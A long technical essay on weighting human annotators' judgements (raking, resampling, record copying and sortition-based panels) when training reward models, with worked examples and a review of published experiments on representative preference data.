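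Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Data Schedule* that the choice between reweighting the loss and changing the data mixture can affect the trained model. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter language models on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Giving the mathematics loss twice the weight of the knowledge loss raised the score on a test of school mathematics from 27.7% to 38.6%, and slightly improved general knowledge too. The same weights also improved both scores with a three-to-one mixture, and reweighting reached combinations of scores that changing the mixture alone did not. But these were single runs, and the accompanying theory assumes two domains that don't conflict, whereas annotators can disagree about the same response. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the methods differ than that loss weights are better.

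A drawback of resampling is that it repeats some comparisons. If every annotator made 20 comparisons and the software drew 20,000, each comparison from an older non-graduate would appear about twice on average, while about 60% of those from young graduates would never appear. Repetition is risky for reward models. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a Cohere language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models were trained on the same data a second time. Repeating only some comparisons may do less damage, but loss weights avoid the risk because every comparison can appear exactly once.

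The simplest method is to copy records. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, multiply every weight by a constant $K$, round the result to a whole number, and include each record that many times. In their example, two-thirds of the annotations come from type A people and one-third from type B, but the population is evenly split, so the weights are 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B. With $K = 4/3$, these become 1 and 2, and including each type B annotation twice balances the data exactly.

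Raked weights are rarely such round numbers. The next table applies the same rule to the four weights in the running example, 0.51, 0.89, 1.22 and 2.14.

| $K$ | Times each record appears | Under 45 | Degree | Size of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 58% | 46% | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2, 4 | 49% | 33% | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 5, 9, 12, 21 | 45% | 35% | 9.9 times |
| Target | | 45% | 35% | |

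With $K=1$, rounding leaves much of the imbalance in place. A larger $K$ corrects this but makes the dataset, and the compute needed for one pass through it, almost ten times larger. Any scaled weight below one half would round to zero and remove the annotator. Dividing by $N_i$ requires even more copying, because a ratio of 127 to 1 between two comparisons would require about 127 copies of one of them. Copying suits datasets like the one Eckman and colleagues used, with few groups and a fixed number of annotations per item. Eckman and colleagues name resampling and loss weights as alternatives.

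### Why a raked pool does not give raked data

All three methods match the annotators as a whole to the population, but not the smaller set of people who judged any particular prompt. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists the average number of annotations per item in three public datasets of human judgements: 3.5 in HelpSteer2, 4 in MultiPref and 7.6 in a set of Reddit summaries. In PRISM, where annotators wrote their own prompts, each conversation has one judge.

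If four annotators chosen at random from the example pool judge a prompt, there is a 41% chance that none of them is an older non-graduate, although that group is about two-fifths of the population. When that happens, weighting cannot represent the group on that prompt because there are no judgments from it to weight. The raked margins hold only on average over many prompts, and the reward model has to infer the missing preferences from older non-graduates' judgments on other prompts.

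When only one annotator judges a prompt, multiplying the loss on that comparison by a weight of 2.14 increases the penalty for error but does not directly change the gap between scores that minimises the loss. Weights still matter because one network scores every prompt, so fitting one person's comparison can worsen the fit to another's on a similar subject. The heavier comparison then has more influence on the resulting scores.

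Raking can also leave individual topics unrepresentative when annotators choose their own subjects. Suppose 30% of the prompts from people aged 45 and over concern elections, compared with 10% from younger people. Before raking, elections make up 16% of the example data. Raking on age raises that to 21%. Older people then supply 79% of the weight on election prompts, though they make up 55% of the population, so the reward model would learn what makes a good answer about elections mostly from them.

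The shift in subjects is useful if a developer wants the data to reflect what the population would ask. But to learn what the population thinks of answers about elections, the developer needs the margins to match the population's within that subject. Raking each subject separately would make the margins match, but young people who chose to ask about elections may not be typical of young people. It would be safer to have a cross-section of annotators judge a shared set of prompts.

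### Do weights matter in large networks?

A simple model can't fit every data point, and weights determine which errors it makes. A large neural network may fit every point, leaving no errors to trade off. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether weights still affect the trained model in that case.

Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many new images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had largely disappeared. Networks trained with different weights gave a test image the same label 82% of the time, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. The effect also faded when they trained BERT, an early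 language model, to recognise paraphrases.

This happens because of the logistic loss, which the Bradley–Terry model also uses. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, making its scores more extreme always lowers the loss further, so the loss has no minimum. Earlier theorists had proved that, for simple linear networks, training then approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Changing the examples' weights doesn't move that boundary, because it depends on their positions.

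Later work narrowed the finding. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained why the effect fades, based on the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach. Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the fading to the shape of the loss instead of the size of the network. The logistic loss falls off exponentially as an example becomes easier. Losses that fall off more slowly restored the effect of the weights, and in some tests models trained with them were up to 9% more accurate than models trained with the weighted standard loss. Byrd and Lipton had already found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network parameters, restored some of the effect, and that removing examples from one class had a lasting effect while weighting the loss did not.

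The best weights may also differ from the usual ratio of population share to sample share. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) finds that weighting works when only a network's last layer is retrained, but that this ratio isn't optimal when the layer has many parameters relative to the data. The same may apply to reward models in which only the final scoring layer is trained, though the experiments were on images.

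For most reward models, it matters more that training stops early. BERT's predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, although people normally trained it for three or four. Reward models are trained for even fewer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes one epoch as common practice, though it notes good results from two or more in several recent projects. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a single epoch worked best for a reward model with 72 billion parameters. During a single epoch, the network has no chance to memorise a comparison before training on it, and the weight directly scales the resulting update.

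Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, studied this early phase by training a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without weights, the network learned to separate the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it separated all four by about step 70. They also proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that suitable weights make the common and rare distinctions emerge at similar speeds without changing the end point of training. Longer training can therefore weaken the practical effect of a weight.

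Annotator weights keep affecting the reward model when annotators disagree about the same pair of responses. If one annotator prefers A and another prefers B, no score difference fits both judgements, so the best fit depends on their weights however long training continues. Datasets with several judgements per pair have such disagreements, but PRISM has almost none because its annotators judged different conversations.

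There is little direct evidence on weighted reward models. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, weighted the Bradley–Terry loss for a different purpose. They gave more weight to comparisons that resembled the language model's new responses, because reinforcement learning moves these away from the responses the reward model was trained on. In one summarisation test, the share of summaries judged better than a reference rose from 59.6% with standard training to 68.6% after one weighted retraining of the reward model and 71.7% after two.

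But Ackermann and colleagues also changed the Kullback–Leibler penalty, and that change alone reached 67.5%. They also flattened their weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of a million to one into about 1.01 to one. The test used one random seed and another reward model instead of human judges. It gives little reason to think that the weights caused most of the improvement.

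Sana and colleagues provide a closer test, since they weighted annotators and trained for two epochs. Their weighted model differed modestly from the unweighted one. The safest course is for a developer to train with and without the weights, then compare both models' predictions with the weighted preference shares on held-out pairs that many annotators judged.

### What a single score learns when groups disagree

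Even if the weights work perfectly, a reward model still has to give each response one score. Suppose that for 60% of the population, response A leads B by two points on the Bradley–Terry scale, so each of them chooses A 88% of the time. For the other 40%, B leads by two points. Overall, A wins

$$0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.119 = 57.6\%$$

of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of $\log(0.576/0.424)$, or about 0.31. This describes nobody. It isn't the average of the two groups' gaps either, which would be 0.4. The fitted score treats a population split between strong opposing views much like one that is nearly indifferent.

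Reinforcement learning then magnifies the small gap. If the two responses start out equally likely and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1, the value that Sana and colleagues used for DPO, the best language model for this reward gives A about 96% of the time. If A's supporters were only 45% of the population after raking, the gap would be −0.15 and A's share would drop to 18%. A modest error in the weights can therefore reverse which response users usually see when the population is almost evenly split, but it would change little when the split is lopsided.

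With three or more responses, the outcome also depends on which alternatives are in the data. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows why. Leaving aside a small regularisation term, the best scores satisfy

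$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b) \qquad \text{for every response } a$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The right side is the Borda count, apart from a constant factor. The left side rises with $r_a$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Annotator weights change the shares $p(a,b)$ but not the voting rule.

Under this rule, the reward model can score another response above the one most people prefer. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Response A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Response B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, so its average is 70%, and the reward model puts B about 0.3 points ahead of A. B's lead comes from everyone preferring it to C, so A would have won if C had not been in the data.

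The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to learn any scores, and comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs. Real datasets don't meet the last condition, because developers choose which models supply the responses. A set with many responses like C would favour B, and raking the annotators would not correct this.

Weights also can't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The reward model learns to favor answers that leave the grants out, although the information is only a slight nuisance to most applicants and very valuable to a few. Raking on income would help if the pool underrepresented poorer students, but if they are a minority of all applicants, correct weights would still leave them outvoted.

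Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank responses correctly by average benefit using comparisons alone. A method can do so when the differences between people behave like the same random noise for every response, but strong group disagreements break that condition. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the possible loss as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the trained model delivers.

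The voting rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, supporters of A could rank B last, which would lower B's Borda count and let A win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the consequences of the theorem, along with the loss of rare but important preferences. Weighting makes the incentive uneven, because an annotator with a weight of five has five times the influence of an annotator with a weight of one.

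Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which exposes disagreement by giving each response a range of scores. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The model's measure of how much the responses themselves explained the scores was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined. This drop revealed the conflict between the two criteria without any record of which one each annotator had used.

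Such methods can show that people disagree, but identifying the groups they fall into takes more information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses, not just comparisons of two. PRISM's scores contain such rankings, but the usual conversion into pairs discards them.

### Giving each group its share

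If no single answer suits everyone, a language model could give each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, call this population-proportional alignment. When 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, standard training without a penalty produces A every time, while their method produces A 51% of the time.

The aim is to match the share of people who rank each response first. Comparisons don't reveal that share directly, but they limit it. Anyone who ranks a response first would choose it over every rival, so the share can't exceed its result against its strongest rival:

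$$u_i = \min_{k\neq i} p(i,k)$$

Kim and colleagues give each response a probability of $u_i/\sum_k u_k$, where $u_i$ is the response's worst result. In the three-response example, the worst results are 60% for A, 40% for B and zero for C, so the method produces A 60% of the time and B 40%. These are exactly the shares of people who rank each first. When the $u_k$ add up to more than one, the match is only approximate, but each response still gets at least $1/\sum_k u_k$ of its proportional share.

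*Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 preprint by Kim, Zhang and colleagues, proves that no method can both guarantee every group a share and always pick a response that beats all others by majority vote. The preprint's own method has a setting that lets the developer choose a balance between the two, and was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the most proportional setting, the method's choices beat a random film 60% of the time, and the worst-served group got 49% of its proportional share. At the most majoritarian setting, the win rate was 78%, the same as for standard training, but at least one group got nothing.

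The results for language models are weaker. In three tests, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on simulated preferences from two groups. Their method performed about as well as DPO, and DPO was more proportional in the test on writing style. Another language model had to estimate the proportions, which adds error.

Proportional alignment doesn't replace raking, because the population it infers is the annotator pool. If 55% of the pool but 35% of the public have degrees, the method will reproduce the pool's preferences. A developer could compute the shares $p(i,k)$ with raked weights and then apply the rule. The weights would correct for the pool's makeup, and the rule would stop a narrow majority from deciding every answer. The rule varies answers at random, which is reasonable for matters of taste but would be a poor way to answer a question about a medication dose.

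## Experiments that trained models on reweighted annotations

No published study appears to have raked the annotators behind a reward model's training data, so the evidence comes from related methods. Eckman and colleagues trained text classifiers after duplicating the judgements of underrepresented annotators, and Sana and colleagues trained language models on PRISM with weights taken from a lottery. Both corrections moved the trained models in the intended direction. It is less clear how much of the gain came from better representation, especially in the lottery experiment.

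### Copying judgements in a simulated pool

Eckman and colleagues simulated their annotators so they would know the correct answer in advance. They started from 3,000 English-language tweets, each with 15 judgements on whether it was offensive and whether it was hate speech, and kept 12 per tweet. Let $p$ be the share of those 12 that called a tweet offensive. Half of the simulated population is type A, who call the tweet offensive with probability $p-\beta$, and the other half is type B, who do so with probability $p+\beta$, with both probabilities clipped to between zero and one. Eckman and colleagues varied $\beta$, the strength of the bias, from 0.05 to 0.30.

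They drew four datasets for each value of $\beta$. The table's last column follows from the two probabilities, ignoring the limits at zero and one.

| Dataset | Type A judgements per tweet | Type B judgements per tweet | Expected change in the share saying "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | none |
| Unbalanced, 9 judgements | 6 | 3 | $-\beta/3$ |
| Unbalanced, 12 judgements | 9 | 3 | $-\beta/2$ |
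| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each included twice | none |

At the strongest bias, the unbalanced pools therefore understate offensiveness by about 10 and 15 percentage points. The unbalanced dataset with 12 judgements is as large as the representative one, so a worse result can't be due to having less data. Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model often used for classification, on each dataset for five epochs and averaged five runs.

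Copying worked for offensive language. The main measure was calibration error, the gap between the model's average predicted probability and the average share of people who called the tweets offensive. This error grew as $\beta$ rose with the unbalanced datasets, but with the adjusted dataset it didn't grow and stayed close to the error of the model trained on representative data.

F1 hardly differed between the datasets. This score, from zero to one, combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the model flags. It uses only yes-or-no predictions, so a fall in the predicted probability from 80% to 70% leaves it unchanged. A developer who tests a reward model only by how often it scores the chosen response higher could similarly miss the effect of weighting, because the gap between two scores can change without their order changing, and the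 size of that gap affects reinforcement learning.

The published calibration measure is also fairly lenient because it averages over all tweets before comparing. An overestimate on one tweet can cancel an underestimate on another, and a model that gave every tweet the same probability could get a perfect score. In their preprint, Eckman and colleagues measured the error tweet by tweet and reported the same pattern. That measure is more relevant to a reward model, which has to get the gap between the scores right for each pair of responses.

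For hate speech, copying did not clearly help. At biases between 0.10 and 0.20, the model trained on representative data had the largest calibration error. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech and the design of the simulation, and some arithmetic supports their explanation. If none of the 12 original judgements called a tweet hate speech and $\beta$ is 0.2, type A people's probability of calling it hate speech can't fall below zero, but type B people's rises to 20%. The representative dataset has a 10% share of hate-speech judgements, compared with 7% and 5% in the unbalanced ones. Calibration is measured against the original share of zero, so the unbalanced datasets look better.

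Eckman and colleagues repeated the experiment with tweets on which people were closely divided, where $p$ was between 0.4 and 0.6. In this range, none of the probabilities reach zero or one, and annotators' backgrounds probably matter most. Copying again improved calibration for offensive language, and there were signs that it helped with hate speech too. But only 267 tweets qualified for offensive language and 360 for hate speech, which is very little data for training and testing a classifier.

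The simulation is a favourable case for weighting because there are only two types of people, everyone within a type behaves alike, and the weights use the characteristic that determines their judgements. In practice, developers have to rely on indirect variables. Suppose they could record only education, and that 60% of type B people and 40% of type A people had degrees. In a pool with two type A people for every type B, graduates would make up 47% of annotators, compared with 50% of the population. Weighting graduates up to 50% would raise type B's share from 33.3% to only 33.9%, when it should be 50%.

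Each dataset was also a single random draw from the simulation. Averaging over the five training runs evens out differences in how the network learned, but not chance differences in which judgements the simulation produced.

### A panel drawn by lot

Sana and colleagues took their weights from sortition, the method of choosing citizens' assemblies by lottery. They set quotas on seven attributes to match the US population, using census figures for most and survey figures for others, such as religion. The LEXIMIN algorithm then computed a lottery over panels of 145 PRISM annotators that met the quotas to within a tenth of each target. Under this lottery, annotator $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ of being on the panel.

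This allowed two kinds of training. The panel model learned only from the annotators on one panel drawn from the lottery. The weighted model learned from all annotators, with $\pi_i$ as annotator $i$'s weight. Sana and colleagues compared both with an unweighted model, a model trained on PRISM's own representative US sample, and the original language model without preference training. They used DPO on Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters.

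The test was based on rules for an AI system that a different group of people had written in an earlier project. About 1,000 US adults, chosen to be broadly representative in age, gender, income and region, had proposed the rules and voted on them. Their 38,252 votes produced a constitution of 75 clauses. Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, write 40 questions for each clause and then rank the five models' answers to all 3,000 questions. It ranked each set of answers five times, in random order.

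The table gives the results for the eight-billion-parameter models. An answer scores four points for first place and none for last. All four trained models had the same number of updates, so smaller datasets were reused more often.

| Training data | Annotators | Pairs | Average uses of each pair | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
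| Everyone, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The panel model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time and beat the model trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6% of the time.

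Weighting had a small effect. It added 0.08 points, about a sixth of the 0.44 points that unweighted preference training had added. The weighted model also scored about 0.04 points higher at each of the two smaller sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Sana and colleagues report that the gain grows with model size, but the largest model came from a different Llama release than the other two, so size was not the only difference.

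The confidence intervals measure how much the results would vary with other questions and rankings, but not with another training run or another panel. Six methods of combining the rankings put the models in the same order, but all six used the same 15,000 rankings. GPT-5.2 was consistent, since its five rankings per question agreed well with one another, but the people who wrote the constitution might not have agreed with it.

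GPT-5.2 also chose the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time, while the weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time. Length alone could explain that win rate only if the weighted model's answers were longer in about 77% of comparisons, which seems unlikely for two models trained on the same pairs.

### Lottery weights and raked weights

Weights from a lottery can differ a lot from raked weights, even when both match the same margins. LEXIMIN maximizes the lowest selection probability, then the next lowest, and so on. This suits a citizens' assembly, where everyone should have a fair chance to take part. Raking instead keeps the weights as even overall as the margins allow.

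Suppose LEXIMIN chooses a panel of 100 from the 1,000 annotators in the running example, with exactly 45 people under 45 and 35 graduates. Older annotators without degrees have a 24.3% chance of selection, and everyone else has about a 6.4% or 6.5% chance. Dividing these chances by the 10% average gives weights that can be compared with the earlier ones.

| Method | Under 45, degree | Under 45, no degree | 45+, degree | 45+, no degree | Odds ratio | Prefer A |
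|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | 0.40 | 1.08 | 1.70 | 1.90 | 1.5 | 47.4% |
| Raking | 0.51 | 0.89 | 1.22 | 2.14 | 3.6 | 48.3% |
| Lottery | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 2.43 | 13.4 | 49.5% |

The lottery raises the lowest weight from 0.51 to 0.64, but it gives older graduates only 6.4% of the weight, although they make up 10% of the pool and 17% of the assumed population. Raking preserves the pool's association between age and education, while the lottery makes it nearly four times as strong. The lottery also lowers the effective sample size from 726 to 661.

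Panel size also limits the weights. An annotator's chance of selection can't exceed 100%, so no weight can exceed the number of annotators divided by the panel size. In Sana and colleagues' experiment, that limit is about 9.6 times the average weight. Choosing half the pool would lower it to twice the average. Raking has no such built-in limit, but Barratt and colleagues show how to add one as a constraint.

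The lottery also has to meet its quotas only approximately. In the panel that Sana and colleagues drew, the largest gap between a group's share and its target was 4.4 percentage points, excluding some ambiguous categories that they gave no quotas. Raking would have matched every margin exactly if a solution existed. So the 52.0% result is evidence that demographic weights can help, but raked weights on the same data might have done better or worse.

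### Why did the panel win?

The simplest reading of the results is that a representative panel works better than a reweighted pool. But Sana and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same training objective on average. Let $L_i$ be the mean loss on annotator $i$'s comparisons, and let $S$ be a panel of $k$ annotators. Since annotator $i$ is on the panel with probability $\pi_i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

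The left side is the panel's loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. The right side is the weighted loss, because the probabilities add up to $k$. The weighted pool therefore has the same demographic make-up as the average panel. Yet the panel model gained 0.53 points over the unweighted model, seven times as much as the weighted model gained and more than unweighted preference training had added. If demographic make-up explained the gains, they should have been about equal.

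The equation concerns the loss of a given model, and a model trained on one panel can still differ from one trained on the average of all panels. But that difference would come from the panel's small size or random selection, not from better representation.

Repetition is the most obvious candidate explanation. The panel model saw each pair about 20 times and the weighted model only twice. The models rank in the same order by score as by repetition, with the panel first, PRISM's US sample second, and the two full datasets last. Extra passes damaged Cohere's reward models, but Sana and colleagues started from language models that had not been trained to hold conversations. Repeated examples may have taught those models to answer more fluently, and GPT-5.2 could have rated fluent answers higher whatever the annotators' demographics.

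Sana and colleagues also tested whether the panel model outperformed the unweighted model because its parameters had changed more during training. They had moved about 15% further from their starting values than the unweighted model's. When the researchers retrained the panel model with 2,200 updates instead of 3,538, the two models' parameters moved about equally far, but the panel model's lead fell only from 0.53 to 0.50 points, so the larger parameter change explains little of the lead. Repetition could still explain it, because the shorter training used each pair about 12 times.

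Chance may also have affected the result, since Sana and colleagues drew only one panel. If the population were evenly split between two responses, the split on a random panel of 145 would typically be off by about four percentage points, and could easily be off by eight. Quotas reduce this variation only to the extent that the seven attributes predict preferences. The panel's members also chose their own topics, so another panel would have had different conversations.

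Although the panel was meant to represent the US public, only 56 of its 145 members took part through PRISM's US study, while 27 came from the UK study and the rest from elsewhere. The quotas did not restrict country, so a British annotator could fill a place meant to represent an American of the same age and education. Sana and colleagues accepted this to have enough people to choose from. Yet the panel model scored higher on an American constitution than the model trained on PRISM's US sample, which is hard to explain by closer resemblance to the US public.

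Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN may have helped by giving people from rare demographic combinations a real chance of selection and by treating demographically identical people equally. These properties might explain the panel's lead over PRISM's US sample, but they can't explain its lead over the weighted model, whose weights came from the same lottery.

A control like Eckman and colleagues' larger unbalanced dataset would help test whether repetition explains the result. Sana and colleagues could draw several panels of 145 annotators at random, ignoring the quotas, and train on each panel for the same number of updates. If these panels did as well as the representative ones, repetition would be the likely cause. If they did clearly worse, demographics would matter more than the comparison with the weighted model suggests.

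Sana and colleagues drew their panel from the existing PRISM annotators, so their experiment compares discarding data with weighting it, both of which are corrections after collection. It does not test their conclusion that representativeness at the collection stage works better than correcting the data afterwards. Recruiting a representative group from the start could work differently, because the developer would not have to choose between balance and quantity.

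The ICML 2026 version is more cautious. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* adds a second preference dataset and calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". The panel still gave the best result on PRISM, but weighting was more competitive where selecting a panel meant discarding much higher-quality data. This is consistent with the view that the panel's advantage on PRISM doesn't generalize. The PRISM panel used only a tenth of the available pairs, and a developer with better or scarcer data would lose more by discarding the rest.

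### Choosing among finished models

When Kirk and colleagues created PRISM, they wanted to train language models on feedback from different groups, such as 100 American men, and measure how well each model served everyone else. This was beyond the scope of their project, so they ran the less direct simulation described earlier, in which each panel chose whichever of the 21 finished models its members had rated highest on average.

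They measured how well the choice suited each group in two ways. The first was the average rating the group gave the chosen model. Because people may use a rating scale differently, the second was how often members of the group preferred that model to the others on screen. Both measures gave similar results, as did the same analysis for the United Kingdom and a version that filled in ratings for models people hadn't seen.

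Besides all-male and all-white panels, Kirk and colleagues simulated representative panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people. The smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that served the population badly. This favors weighting a large pool over cutting it down to a small balanced panel. The argument weakens if a few annotators carry most of the weight, because the effective sample size then falls as well.

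The design somewhat favours representative panels, since Kirk and colleagues drew the panel members from the same people whose welfare they measured. They note that the samples are too small to be reliably representative on characteristics that nobody recorded. They also note that groups may choose different models because they talked about different subjects rather than because they wanted different answers, and the simulation can't separate the two.

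Even an ideal panel would have left most people with a model they did not like best. In the US sample, the most popular model was the top choice only 45% of the time when people saw it alongside up to three others, and it would have done no better against all 20 other models. Reweighting can change which model wins, but no weighting would make any of these models the first choice of a majority.

### The nearest uses of raking

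*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) applied raking to simulated survey respondents with assigned demographics rather than to human annotators. Raking each panel of 500 to its target margins changed the study's average score from 17.56 to 17.71 with one answer format and from 10.64 to 10.60 with another.

The small effect was to be expected because the panels were already within 5.4 percentage points of their targets. When a variable has two categories, raking on it alone changes an estimate by the change in one category's share multiplied by the difference in preferences between the categories. With a 30-point difference in preferences, a 5.4-point correction moves the estimate by 1.6 points. In the running example, raking cuts the share of graduates from 55% to 35%, so the same difference in preferences would move the estimate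 by six points. Annotator pools can be that unbalanced, so the result for the simulated panels does not reliably predict the effect of raking on preference data.

The simulated panels had another weakness that raking could not fix. Each demographic attribute was assigned independently, so attributes that go together in the population had no real association in the panels.

Survey weights have also been used to evaluate reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses a reward model to score each possible answer to survey questions and converts the scores into a distribution of opinions. It then compares this distribution with the answers of demographic groups, weighting the respondents where the survey provides weights. The ranking of groups by how closely a model matched their opinions was fairly consistent across reward models. Running the same test on a reward model trained with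 and without raked weights would show whether raking brings it closer to the groups its annotator pool underrepresents.

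## Which variables to rake on, and what each one costs

Raking on a variable corrects an estimate only if the variable is related both to people's preferences and to whether they are in the annotator pool. Battaglia and colleagues recommend choosing variables that meet both conditions. In *Target Estimation and Adjustment Weighting*, Caughey, Berinsky and colleagues (2020) note that an unrepresentative sample can bias an estimate if whatever made it unrepresentative is related to the outcome.

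A formula shows why it takes both. For each cell $c$, let $p_c$ be its share of the population, $m_c$ the share of its people who prefer response A, and $s_c$ the fraction of its people who end up in the pool, with bars for population averages. If the annotators in each cell have the same preferences as everyone else in it, the unweighted estimate is too high by

$$\frac{1}{\bar{s}}\sum_c p_c\,(s_c-\bar{s})(m_c-\bar{m})$$

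The sum is zero if people in every cell are equally likely to be in the pool, or if every cell has the same preferences.

The cost comes from the spread of the weights. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, measure it with a formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

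The effective sample size is $n_{\text{eff}} = (\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is annotator $i$'s weight. If all annotators' answers are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, the same as a plain average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ people. The design effect is the ratio $n/n_{\text{eff}}$, where $n$ is the number of annotators.

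In the running example of 1,000 annotators, the squares of the four-cell weights add up to 1,377, so the effective sample size is 726. The margin of error for an evenly split question rises from 3.1 to 3.6 percentage points. The next table shows what each variable contributes. Its fifth row adds an invented variable, the device people mainly use to go online. Half the population mainly uses a phone, but only a fifth of the annotators in each cell do, and device use is unrelated to preferences.

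| Raked on | Under 45 | Degree | Effective sample size | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 55% | 1,000 | 57.8% |
| Age | 45% | 47% | 771 | 52.6% |
| Education | 65% | 35% | 861 | 49.5% |
| Age and education | 45% | 35% | 726 | 48.3% |
| Age, education and device | 45% | 35% | 465 | 48.3% |
| Target population | 45% | 35% | | 47.4% |

Education is the better single variable to rake on here because it removes more of the error and reduces the effective sample size less. Adding device removes more than a third of the remaining effective sample without changing the estimate. Raking on a variable that affected preferences but whose distribution in the sample already matched the population's would remove little error and would not reduce the effective sample size.

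When variables are unrelated, their design effects multiply. Raking 1,000 annotators on ten unrelated variables, each with a design effect of 1.1, would reduce the effective sample size to 386. When variables are related, the combined design effect is smaller than the product, because correcting one variable partly corrects the other. Age and education have separate design effects of 1.30 and 1.16, but raking on both gives 1.38 rather than their product, 1.51.

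Developers may also rake on a variable to make the sample look representative. Battaglia and colleagues note that gender may have little to do with the outcome or with who responds, but that matching the population on it preserves a sample's "face validity".

### How much demographics explain

HUMAINE, a study that Prolific runs with its own participants, measures how much demographic groups differ in which AI models they prefer. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who compared 28 models. Each person chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, the person picked the better model or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities. Petrova and colleagues recruited within 22 groups defined by country and by age,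 ethnicity or politics, then adjusted the results to census data.

Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it fell from second to tenth. Age meets both conditions for a useful raking variable, because preferences vary with it and annotator pools tend to be young.

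Ranks can exaggerate differences, though. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preference could move one of them several places. People also chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have been judging different kinds of conversation. The study did not compare groups by education, gender or income, so it cannot show whether age matters more than these variables.

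Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which analyses data up to June 2026 from 23,707 people and 51 models, gives demographics a much smaller role. It mostly concerns how people reach a verdict. In about 42% of decisive votes, nearly all the narrower qualities favoured the overall winner. In 41%, some qualities decided the vote and the others were tied, and in 17% at least one quality favoured the loser. People repeated the same way of judging 2.7 times as often as expected by chance, even on unrelated topics. But age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the variation in judging style.

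Prolific's best predictions of which response a person would pick were right about 66% of the time when based on the conversation alone. Adding the person's profile or past judgements hardly changed that.

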